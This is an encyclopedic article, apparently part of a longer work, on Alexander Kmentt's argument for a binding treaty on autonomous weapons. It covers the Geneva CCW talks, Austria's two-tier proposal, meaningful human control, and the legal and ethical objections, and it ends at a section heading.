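# Alexander Kmentt's case for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

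## Who Alexander Kmentt is and what treaty he wants

Alexander Kmentt is an Austrian diplomat who campaigns for an international treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. He directed the disarmament department of the Austrian foreign ministry from 2011 to 2016 and again from 2021. Since December 2025 he has represented Austria at the United Nations in Geneva, where states have discussed these weapons since 2014.

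Kmentt's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), an article in the journal Arms Control Today, is the fullest statement of his case. He argues that the law of war assumes human beings decide whom to attack. A weapon whose operators cannot understand or predict its behaviour breaks that assumption and leaves it unclear who answers for an unlawful killing. He also argues that letting machines target people offends human dignity, and that these weapons are likely to spread widely, lower the threshold for using force and speed up escalation. He therefore wants states to negotiate a treaty or protocol that legally binds those that join it. It would prohibit the autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the rest so that people keep control of them. He wants this done before armies deploy the weapons widely, and he does not think willing states should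 wait for every military power to agree.

### His background in nuclear disarmament

Kmentt became known for his work on nuclear disarmament. According to the biographical note to a speech he gave in April 2026, published as Kmentt's *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* (2026), he was one of the architects of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and of the earlier diplomatic initiative on the humanitarian impact of nuclear arms. In that initiative, states without nuclear arms worked with humanitarian organisations to turn diplomatic attention from deterrence to what a nuclear explosion does to people. It led to the treaty, which states negotiated in 2017 without the nuclear powers. That history is relevant to his present campaign because it shows that a determined majority of states can write a disarmament treaty without the weapon's main owners, but that those owners can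 then decline to join.

His first term as disarmament director covered the years of the humanitarian initiative. He then spent three years in Brussels as Austria's representative on the European Union's Political and Security Committee and one year as a visiting research fellow at King's College London, before returning to the directorship in 2021. He presented his credentials as Austria's Permanent Representative in Geneva in December 2025, according to the UN Information Service's *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2025). Until then, he did almost all his work on autonomous weapons as director, including the Vienna conference described below.

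### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon attacks without a person choosing the specific target or the moment. For example, soldiers might program a drone to attack anything whose shape and heat match those of a tank, then launch it towards an area ten kilometres across. The drone circles until its sensors register a match, then dives and explodes. The soldiers chose the area and the type of target, but they may not learn what the drone hit until afterwards.

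A remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper is not an autonomous weapon, at least in ordinary use. Its crew may sit thousands of kilometres away, but they watch the video, and a person picks the target and fires. People easily confuse the two. UN News, for example, illustrated its story *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) with a photograph of a Reaper.

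States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and their disputes concern borderline cases. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), in which Secretary-General António Guterres collected governments' views, records several of these disputes. Some governments want to exclude automatic air and missile defences, which fire at incoming objects faster than a crew could. They point out that armies have used these systems for decades without legal controversy, and that the algorithms are deterministic, so the same input gives the same response. The usual definition, read literally, would include such defences. Governments also disagree on whether an autonomous weapon must contain artificial intelligence. Several insist that a weapon still counts as autonomous if the human input has no real effect on which target it selects or attacks.

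The usual term in UN documents is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Austria leaves out "lethal", arguing that the law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death.

### The three rules at issue

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits whom and what a warring party may attack, and how. Kmentt's legal argument relies on three of its rules.

Distinction obliges attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. They also may not attack soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The rule on precautions obliges those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians. They must check what the target is, choose means that endanger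 fewer people, and call the attack off if the facts turn out to be different.

The tank-hunting drone could fail to meet each of these requirements. A tractor under a tarpaulin might match the stored profile, which is a problem of distinction. If a real tank is beside a full clinic, proportionality requires someone to weigh the military value of destroying it against the harm to patients, and that value depends on the commander's plan, which the drone's sensors cannot detect. If a column of refugees enters the area an hour after launch, precautions require somebody to notice and be able to stop the attack. These problems don't prove that every such drone is unlawful, since the same machine might raise none of them on a short flight over an empty desert. Kmentt therefore asks for rules on how people use most autonomous weapons and a ban on only some.

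### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

Autonomous weapons reached the UN's agenda in 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported on them to the Human Rights Council. States then took the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The convention itself contains general provisions, and the bans and restrictions are in five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons made under the CCW would be a sixth protocol.

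Informal meetings began in 2014. In 2016 the member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, and it had no power to negotiate a treaty. Its last mandate, from 2023 to 2026, was to develop "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The final words left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected possible rules in successive drafts known as the rolling text. The member states were to decide at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 whether to open negotiations.

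Both bodies decide by consensus, which in the CCW means that a single state can block a proposal even if a majority supports it. By September 2026, 70 member states, more than half, wanted to move to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Two months later, the Review Conference ended without a mandate to negotiate, after Russia refused to accept that word, as Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

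In his article, Kmentt names only Russia as having done the blocking. He says other states developing the weapons have shown limited interest in a binding agreement. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, names the United States as well as Russia.

The talks have produced one significant agreed text, the 11 guiding principles of 2019. Kmentt summarises them as settling that IHL applies in full to autonomous weapons, that human beings must retain responsibility for decisions to use them, and that human accountability must last through a weapon's whole life cycle. A state that accepted the principles therefore cannot argue that a machine bears the responsibility instead of a person. But the principles are not binding, they prohibit no weapon, and they leave open how much a person must know or be able to do to be meaningfully responsible. *Lethal autonomous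 weapon systems* (2024), a webinar summary from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), describes the principles as requiring humans to keep "control and responsibility". That is a stronger reading than Kmentt's, and states have argued about control since 2019. At the webinar, the German researcher Anja Dahlmann called 2019 the turning point of the talks and saw little progress towards binding rules after it.

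### The joint call of October 2023

On 5 October 2023, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), jointly urged world leaders to agree on a new binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" for these weapons and to finish negotiating it by 2026, UN News reported. The ICRC has special standing on the issue as the traditional guardian of IHL. According to Human Rights Watch, the proposed treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and restrict all others to keep their use lawful and ethically acceptable. Guterres had already named the 2026 date that July in a policy paper, the New Agenda for Peace.

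The appeal has moral weight but no legal force, because only states can open negotiations. It gave supporters of a treaty a deadline to hold governments to, and Kmentt has invoked it repeatedly. Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal in August 2026, four months before the deadline. They warned that the world had come "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

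### The Vienna conference of April 2024

Austria's largest single effort was "Humanity at the Crossroads", a conference at Vienna's Hofburg palace on 29 and 30 April 2024. It drew more than 1,000 participants, including delegates from 144 states. At the VCDNP webinar two weeks earlier, Kmentt had said that the GGE's mandate was too narrow for the ethical questions and that Austria wanted more states and more of civil society in the discussion. He also said that delegates would not negotiate an outcome document, and that the chair would write a summary and send it to the UN Secretary-General.

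The Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, chaired the conference, and Kmentt had a smaller visible role. The programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) lists him as the only speaker in the closing session and as co-moderator, with Costa Rica's ambassador in Geneva, of a panel on future relations between humans and technology. Klare attributes the closing summary to Schallenberg. Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian diplomat who works on the subject in Geneva, writes in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) that Kmentt read it out. Both accounts can be true if Schallenberg issued the text as chair and Kmentt delivered it.

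The summary, which the United Nations report prints in full, contains most of the arguments that Kmentt later made under his own name. It asserts a "strong convergence" on prohibiting autonomous weapons that are ethically unacceptable or that nobody can use in accordance with international law, and on regulating the rest. It states that accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and that users who cannot adequately understand a system or confine it to a specific context cannot control it, and so cannot use it lawfully. It describes the targeting of people as "a most pressing ethical issue" and lists the dangers of biased data, proliferation to armed groups and escalation between machines. It ends with a commitment to work urgently for "an international legal instrument".

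By its own terms, the text is the chair's alone and does not affect states' positions, so the "strong convergence" is Austria's assessment. Klare's report partly supports that assessment. He found that most of the states represented favoured negotiating a treaty, but that Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States still regarded the CCW as the right place for the discussion. The organisers themselves conceded that the conference had reached no conclusion on how to regulate autonomous weapons.

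Austria invited states to associate themselves with the summary, and the number that did is a better measure of support than attendance. Twenty states had joined when the UN printed the text in mid-2024. Three months after the conference the total was 30, according to *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, a commentary in the newsletter Spoiler Alert. Kmentt put the total at 40 at the start of 2025. The first 20 included three NATO members (Albania, Belgium and Hungary) and no permanent member of the Security Council.

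The conference also put the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" into circulation. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* (2024) quotes Schallenberg's opening remarks to the delegates: "This is the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation!" He was alluding to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The phrase recurs in the summary that Kmentt read out. In his article, Kmentt does not claim to have coined the phrase, but he explains the parallel. After 1945, scientists from the bomb project called for controls on nuclear weapons, but Cold War politics prevailed and an arms race followed. The comparison works as a warning about timing but fits the weapons less well. In a speech in April 2026, Kmentt said that autonomous weapons are not weapons of mass destruction and that manufacturers will sell them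 at relatively low prices.

### Kmentt's own views and Austria's

Kmentt wrote the Arms Control Today article in his own name, and a closing note separates his views from those of the Austrian government. He was still its disarmament director, so his views cannot have differed much from the government's, but he is blunter in the article than in his official statements. He calls it "disingenuous" to insist on universal consensus before regulating, and writes that a few states favoured the CCW because they knew its working methods would let them block progress.

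Kmentt presented Austria's position in an April 2026 speech to a meeting of the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for the Asia-Pacific. He used "we" to mean the Austrian government. He did not name any state that was blocking a treaty, and he accepted that the concerns of "a few remaining countries" needed an answer.

Austria's written papers are unsigned. The most useful is Austria (2024), its reply to the Secretary-General's request for views. Kmentt ran the responsible department when Austria filed it and presumably had a hand in it, but its wording commits the government and cannot be attributed to him. The paper and Kmentt's own article differ in substance on weapons aimed at people. Austria (2024) demands a prohibition on autonomous weapons that select and attack persons in a way that violates human dignity. In his article, Kmentt objects to such weapons on ethical grounds and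 complains that the rolling text of November 2024 does not deal with them effectively, but he does not propose a ban.

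## The legal argument: two tiers of rules and meaningful human control

Kmentt writes that international humanitarian law (IHL) is "a body of law that was designed around humans and human decision-making". Its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions require people to judge a situation and answer for the result. Soldiers who launch an autonomous weapon make only part of that judgement.

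Kmentt is concerned with systems that their users do not understand well enough, cannot reliably predict or cannot confine to a particular context. A commander who does not know which features the software reacts to cannot tell whether it will distinguish a soldier from a farmer. If the commander cannot predict where and how often it will strike, they cannot estimate the civilian harm and weigh it against the military gain. And without limits on place and time, nobody can check in advance what the facts will be at the moment of attack. Austria (2025), a set of remarks for UN consultations in New York that May, adds that a person's legal status can change quickly, for example when a soldier surrenders. Austria doubts that software working from statistical probabilities can recognise such changes without human control.

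IHL places duties on states and people, so a machine cannot break the law or stand trial. If a weapon kills unlawfully and no person foresaw or controlled what it did, there may be nobody to hold responsible, which Austria calls an accountability gap.

Austria accepts that existing law applies in full to autonomous weapons and already forbids any weapon that cannot comply with it, but argues that the law is too general. Its best evidence is the practice of legal review. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, must check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. Austria points out that the effectiveness of a review "correlates directly with the specificity of the rules" that reviewers apply. If a drone in trials mistook a civilian truck for a military one once in 50 attempts, reviewers in two countries could reach opposite verdicts in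 good faith, because the rule of distinction sets no acceptable error rate, test conditions or maximum flight time. A treaty might not set an error rate either, but a limit on area or duration would at least give reviewers something to check. Austria adds that reviews come after engineers have finished designing and testing a system, when changes are expensive, and wants legal requirements to apply from the earliest stages of development.

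### The two tiers

Kmentt wants a treaty on the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates all others. Austria set out its version in its 2024 submission to the UN, with two prohibitions:

- Systems with effects that "cannot be adequately explained, predicted or sufficiently controlled", because they would violate IHL.
- Systems that select and attack persons "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person", the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience.

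States would regulate all other autonomous weapons to ensure meaningful human control over their use.

Supporters of the approach disagree about how much to prohibit. Kmentt's article does not propose a ban based on dignity. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, a June 2026 advocacy paper, goes further than Austria and would ban every autonomous weapon that targets people directly. Austria's qualifier leaves open that a weapon might target soldiers without violating their dignity, and its submission contains no test for whether targeting violates dignity.

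The word "explained" is also a problem. Engineers can measure how often image-recognition software makes mistakes without being able to say why it made a particular one. If the ban required an explanation of each choice, it would cover most weapons that use such software to find targets. If users only had to explain what the weapon will probably do, and in which conditions it fails, the ban would cover far fewer. The looser reading fits Austria's sentence better, because the sentence is about effects and includes the word "adequately". But the sentence doesn't settle what counts as adequate. Kmentt concedes that states still disagree about how much predictability, understanding and control is enough, and therefore about where prohibition should begin.

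### What meaningful human control requires

Meaningful human control means that a person understands a weapon, its setting and its limits well enough to foresee, judge and answer for its effects. Austria's submission breaks it down into three conditions. Users need a functional understanding of the weapon, which presumably means knowing what it responds to and when it fails rather than being able to read its code. They must also adequately assess the context in which they will use it. Based on these two, they must set any necessary limits on duration, geographical area, the number of engagements and the types of target. Austria writes that such limits "may be required", so they can vary. The same drone might need tighter limits near a town than over open sea.

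None of these conditions requires a person to approve each target. Such a requirement would ban all autonomous weapons, which are defined as weapons that attack without further human intervention. Under Austria's scheme, people exercise control mostly before launch, by choosing a situation in which they can foresee what the weapon will do. An operator must be able to assess those effects both legally and morally.

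If a weapon's software learns while in use and changes its behaviour after launch, the crew's understanding of the weapon may be out of date by the time it attacks, and so may the legal review. Austria said in 2025 that states had not sufficiently discussed when a changed system needs a new review or how far a system may learn during an operation, but it did not propose a threshold for either.

Austria is also worried about nominal human input. An operator who has two seconds to approve each target that a computer proposes may press the button without judging the target. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily automation bias. If a treaty applied only to weapons with no human intervention at all, an army could escape it by adding such an operator. Austria therefore wants rules that states cannot evade this way, although it has not said how much time or information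 would make an approval genuine.

### An illustration: the drones near Bakhmut

A reported Ukrainian test can illustrate how the tiers would work. In 2024, ten autonomous drones hit a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers. They were probably the first people killed in such an attack, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), which cites reporting by New Scientist. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI identified the targets. After launching the drones at an area, he said, "we know everything will be dead" there.

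Soldiers are normally lawful targets, so the deaths do not settle whether the attack was lawful. Under Austria's ban on uncontrollable weapons, the answer would depend on what the crew knew at launch. Kokhanovskyy's remark can support either side. If the field held only enemy soldiers, and recent surveillance had confirmed it, the effects were predictable. But if the drones would have struck anything alive there, they could not have spared a medic, a wounded man or a passing civilian. Deciding would require knowing what the software had learned to recognise, how often it erred in trials, when somebody last checked the field and whether the drones could stray out of it.

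The ban on targeting people would apply only if the software searched for human figures rather than vehicles and equipment. In that case, the ICRC's version would prohibit the weapon outright, while under Austria's version states could still argue about whether it violated the soldiers' dignity.

If neither ban applied, the attack would come under the regulations. The crew had selected an area, and the ten drones could make at most ten strikes because each explodes on impact. Whether the crew had meaningful control would depend on how long the drones could fly, what types of target they could attack and whether anyone could call them back.

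### The December 2025 text and the September 2026 report

States in Geneva came fairly close to these demands and then retreated. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, records provisional consensus on many of them. A July 2026 draft went further in some respects, but the final report, which the group adopted on 4 September 2026, deleted several of the July additions along with other text.

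| Subject | Austria | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Report of September 2026 and its July draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban if users cannot adequately explain, predict or control the effects | Ban on use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires | July draft kept the ban and added duties on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability; states deleted the added duties in September |
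| Weapons aimed at people | Ban if they violate dignity | No ban | No ban in the July draft |
| Standard of control | "Meaningful human control" | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Understanding | Users must have it | States should ensure that users and commanders understand the weapon's capabilities and limits | Use and effects must be such that people can understand them |
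| Ethics | Operators must be able to judge effects morally | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | States deleted the reference |
| Manufacture and transfer | Review throughout research, development, acquisition and use | States shall refrain from making, acquiring or transferring unlawful systems | The chair deleted the paragraph |
| Types of target | Limits where necessary | Use only against "military objects" | July draft dropped the limit |

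The December text lacks the word "meaningful", but this matters less than it might seem because the text lists the same four limits as Austria, on types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. It also has a clause against a system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The bigger weakness is that states only "should" take these measures. The text also recommends steps against automation bias, but it has no rule to stop a person's nominal approval from counting as human control.

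Another clause lets states either keep the ability to deactivate a weapon in time or build in a mechanism such as self-destruction. A drone that has lost contact with its crew could therefore satisfy the clause with a self-destruct timer, even though nobody could stop it if civilians appeared.

The loss of the predictability duties is more serious. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which comments on the July draft, treats them as necessary alongside the ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. The ban forbids a commander to launch such a weapon, while the predictability duties would have required states to ensure that the weapons they field behave predictably. The ban probably survived, since Turkey still listed the paragraph containing it among the mandatory ones hours before adoption. Human Rights Watch reports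 that the final text also dropped references to design and development and narrowed its scope to IHL, leaving out the human rights law that Austria wants covered.

According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the group's chair, in den Bosch, said he removed the paragraph on manufacture because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria regretted the deletion.

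Other cuts came later and less openly. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats led an intensive rewrite in the last 15 hours, partly behind closed doors. The Post relied on anonymous sources, but Austria said publicly the same month that "a few delegations" had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. The Post also reported that a requirement for human review before attacks on AI-selected targets had been removed. The requirement was probably a version of the December clause on human assessment of legal obligations, because a duty to review every target would have contradicted the definition of an autonomous weapon.

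The definition also changed, from a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components in December to components "operating together" in the final version. These components must be able to find and attack a target in a way that results in loss of life. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording could include separate sensors and data systems in a network. That reading is close to the broad definition Austria wanted, although Austria had opposed any reference to lethality.

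The definition may also have an exception that matters for cases like Bakhmut. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch distinguished on 4 September between a category of targets, within which the machine chooses, and a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have identified, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses within a category counts as autonomous. This implies that a weapon sent against a formation its crew has identified may not count, even if the software picks the individual soldiers. If the Ukrainian crew had spotted a particular unit before launch, their drones might fall outside the definition.

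### The objection that existing law is enough

Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters story that ThePrint carried in March 2026. The most detailed statement of this view is *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), by the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, South Korea and Japan. Poland later joined them.

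Their paper overlaps heavily with the two-tier approach. It rules out developing autonomous weapons unless their effects can be anticipated and controlled as distinction and proportionality require. It recommends testing, legal reviews, measures against automation bias and a responsible chain of human command. It also lists limits on target types, duration, area and scale, but only as precautions for states to consider. The main disagreement is over Article 7, under which the articles clarify existing law and create no new obligation.

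The six governments prefer a flexible standard to fixed limits. Their draft allows a soldier to rely on an autonomous function in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on the function's expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. They add that using an autonomous weapon could be a precaution if it endangers fewer civilians than the alternatives. In that case, a rigid limit on flight time might force an army to use a cruder weapon. But Austria's limits also vary with the circumstances, so this objection is stronger against a badly drafted treaty than against Austria's proposal.

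Russia's objections are broader. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with IHL but wants each state to choose the form and methods, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

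Austria replies that states regularly write specific rules for particular weapons even though general IHL already applies, as they did in the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. Austria also argues that governments mean different things by "control" and "predictability", so leaving the details to each of them would produce different laws in practice. For example, on the day the report was adopted, Turkey's delegate joined the consensus but stated that the references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant human control.

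That example supports Austria's claim that the law is unclear, but it also shows that a treaty might not fix this. States could sign one with equally vague words and go on interpreting them differently. New rules would help only if they were more specific than the ones states have accepted so far. Kmentt also argues that clear rules would help commanders and manufacturers, but they too would benefit only if the rules were that specific.

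### The objection that the accountability gap stays open

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, wants a treaty but thinks the September report would leave the accountability gap open. He is concerned about drones that fly without a link to their operators, often because the enemy is jamming the signal. Only decisions made before launch can then count as human control. International criminal law generally requires intent tied to a specific attack, so he thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while nobody is monitoring it.

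His main example is a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew without a link to the operators, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that the operators selected a category of target and did not choose the victims. But petrol stations are normally civilian objects, and if this one had no military use, the people who chose it planned an unlawful attack before the drone made any mistake. His argument applies better to cases where operators choose a lawful type of target, such as battle tanks, and the software mistakes something else for one.

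Austria argues that accountability depends on meaningful human control, and that those who authorise an attack must be able to explain and predict its foreseeable effects. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) makes the same point to the expert group. Such a rule would move the legal question from the killing to the launch. A commander would break it by launching a drone without knowing how it behaves, whatever the drone later hit.

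This reply only partly closes the gap. A state that breaks a treaty is responsible for the breach even if none of its soldiers intended the result. Convicting a commander is harder, because the reckless launch would first have to be made a crime, which Austria's submission does not propose. Under the December text, states must ensure individual accountability, suppress violations and investigate incidents, but their courts would still apply existing definitions of war crimes. In 2025 Austria acknowledged that commanders might lack the knowledge or intent needed for liability, and asked other states how best to deal with this.

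Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants the companies that build unpredictable weapons to be liable for them. Austria asks only that states make sure industry knows what international law requires.

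## The ethical, human rights and security arguments

Kmentt believes that even if the expert group finished its work on IHL, states would have dealt with only one set of problems. IHL allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, and it has no specific rule on whether a person must choose each target. It applies in armed conflict, so a treaty confined to it would not bind police or border guards in peacetime. Autonomous weapons could also make wars easier to start, even if the armies using them obey every rule of IHL.

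### Machines that decide whom to kill

Kmentt gives ethics only a few sentences in his article. He writes that automating force challenges "core principles of human dignity", especially when weapons target individuals. Austria gave more of the reasoning in its May 2025 remarks, where it raised several separate objections.

Austria objects that a weapon that selects people by sensor readings, such as a body's heat and outline, reduces them to data points, and therefore to objects. The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody should treat a human being as a mere thing. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, quoted in a blog post on what the dignity claim means (ICRC, 2018), hold that anyone who lets a programmed machine choose to kill people has given up on human dignity altogether.

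Austria also objects to the "lack of human judgement and empathy" in autonomous weapons. Soldiers sometimes choose not to shoot an enemy they could lawfully shoot, for example because the enemy is asleep or obviously terrified, whereas an autonomous weapon would fire once its software found a match.

Bias is a more practical worry. Kmentt fears that systems programmed to tell demographic groups apart will reproduce biases in their training data and harm people who are already marginalised. If most pictures of fighters in the data show men of one ethnic group, the software may mistake farmers from that group for fighters. Researchers have documented such bias in civilian software, but neither Kmentt nor Austria cites a case involving a weapon. Stop Killer Robots argues that developers can reduce bias but never eliminate it, and treats this as a reason to ban weapons that target people. Soldiers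 have prejudices too, so the question is whether software would do worse. Its bias could cause harm on a larger scale, since thousands of weapons might share one faulty dataset.

Finally, Kmentt fears that armies will drop protections for wounded soldiers if those protections prove "inconvenient to the drive for automation". This objection and the one about bias both concern mistakes, so better software could in principle resolve them. The objections about data and mercy would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person.

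### Objections to the dignity argument

Bernhard Koch, acting director of the Institute for Theology and Peace in Hamburg, doubts that dignity can support a treaty. In *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics* (2024), he points out that other military systems also reduce people to data points. Anyone who considers this a violation of dignity must condemn those systems too, and armies that already use them successfully are unlikely to agree. Koch adds that imprecise weapons have left many soldiers to die slowly and in misery, so autonomous weapons might be preferable on grounds of dignity if they killed instantly.

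Koch then tries to improve the argument. In his view, someone who kills a human being should at least be aware of doing so. A machine has no consciousness, so to it, killing a person is no different from moving "a pile of stones or potatoes", and people who use such a machine avoid giving their victim the recognition they owe. Koch admits that this rests on a moral intuition and that other cultures and religions may understand dignity differently. But the crew that launches a drone usually knows that people will die, much as an artillery crew does. Koch therefore needs to explain why somebody must have that awareness when the weapon selects its target, and not only at launch.

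Others also doubt the dignity argument. Sharkey (2018) surveyed several of its critics, and the Polish philosopher Maciek Zając rejects it outright. In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, Zając (2024) argues that an army that obeys the law of war already respects enemy soldiers' worth as far as it can, since they are trying to kill its own people. He says that showing them more mercy would endanger others, including civilians, which he calls "morally unacceptable". He asks supporters of the argument to name a specific duty towards enemy soldiers that an otherwise lawful autonomous attack would breach.

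States have sometimes adopted stricter rules than the general law of war, which counts against Zając's view that the general law already settles what soldiers owe each other. ICRC (2026), a position paper, cites the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding lasers. An army could aim either weapon at soldiers alone. But those weapons cause particularly cruel injuries, whereas a bullet causes the same injury whether a person or an algorithm aims it. The precedents show that ethical concerns can lead to new law, but they do not identify the duty that Zając asks for.

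The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) predicts that armies will prefer weapons that can switch between autonomous and remote-controlled operation. An outsider could then rarely tell whether a weapon had killed autonomously and so violated the victim's dignity.

Kmentt answers none of these objections in his article or his April 2026 speech. Opponents of the weapons also disagree about how much to rely on dignity. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) argues for putting dignity first, while Koch advises campaigners to stress the security risks. Kmentt uses both arguments without ranking them.

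### The Martens clause

Kmentt relies on the Martens clause to connect ethics with law. The clause, which Bilgeri quotes in Ethik und Militär, first appeared in the preamble to a Hague convention of 1899. Under the clause, people are still protected where the treaty has no rule, by principles that come from custom and from "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". Kmentt takes this to mean that the public conscience should guide decisions about what is acceptable in war, and that the law should respond to the wider needs of society. He uses the clause to argue for new law and does not argue that it already bans autonomous weapons.

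Lawyers agree that the Martens Clause is part of the law of war but disagree about what it requires. Rupert Ticehurst, whose 1997 article Bilgeri cites, found no accepted interpretation. On the narrowest reading, the clause is only a reminder that customary law still applies after states adopt a treaty. On a wider reading, an act can be unlawful even if no treaty forbids it. On the widest, humanity and public conscience are legal standards in themselves, so a weapon could be illegal because it offends them. The International Court of Justice confirmed in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the clause still applies, but it did not find those weapons unlawful in every circumstance.

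Kmentt's argument works on any of these readings, because a government can always cite the public conscience as a reason to negotiate. Austria's proposed ban on targeting people relies more heavily on the clause, because it would make "the dictates of public conscience" part of the test for which weapons are illegal. Austria has not explained who would determine what those dictates are. The test might rely on opinion polls, votes in the General Assembly or the judgement of a court.

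The GGE on LAWS included a version of the clause in its December 2025 text, and Finland spoke in favour of including it, according to a UN transcript. But the text contains no specific rule on autonomous weapons based on the clause.

### Weapons that target people

Anti-personnel autonomous weapons are the hardest case for a treaty. A person's status can change in seconds, for example through surrender, whereas a tank or a military radar is military by nature. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. It cites the rule against "no quarter", which forbids attackers to decide that there will be no survivors. But infantry do much of the fighting in most wars, so armies have an obvious use for weapons that can find them.

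Kmentt criticises the November 2024 rolling text on this point, but he also welcomes it as a sign that many states are close to agreeing on the key rules. He evidently does not want to delay negotiations until states settle the question.

In its 2025 remarks, Austria called for more discussion of the "rules and limits" for anti-personnel weapons, which suggests that some of these weapons would remain lawful under its qualified ban. A government that agreed with Zając could sign the treaty and still conclude that the ban on violating dignity added nothing to what IHL already prohibits.

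Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a complete ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons" (reprinted in ICRC, 2022). Spoljaric repeated the demand at the Vienna conference, telling delegates that the ethical risks were "too stark" and the potential harm to protected people too high (ICRC, 2024). In August 2026 the ICRC proposed a treaty clause that would ban autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile represents people. The first part closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty.

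This test is much easier to apply than Austria's, because it does not require anyone to define dignity. But it would not cover a drone that searches for armoured personnel carriers, even if the drone killed ten soldiers inside one. Those soldiers would also die without anyone having chosen them, so dignity alone does not explain why the ICRC's test excludes the drone. The risk of mistakes explains it better, because a sensor can recognise an armoured vehicle more easily than an attempt to surrender.

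The ICRC, too, was willing to start talks without its clause. In August it told states that the draft before them, which had no such ban, was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and asked them to add one. States then failed to open negotiations in November. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law and policy blog on 3 December 2026, calls for the ban again, and its subtitle refers to "the urgent need to revisit a specific prohibition". The proposal is precisely worded, but there are no negotiations in which states could adopt it.

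### The claim that autonomous weapons could spare civilians

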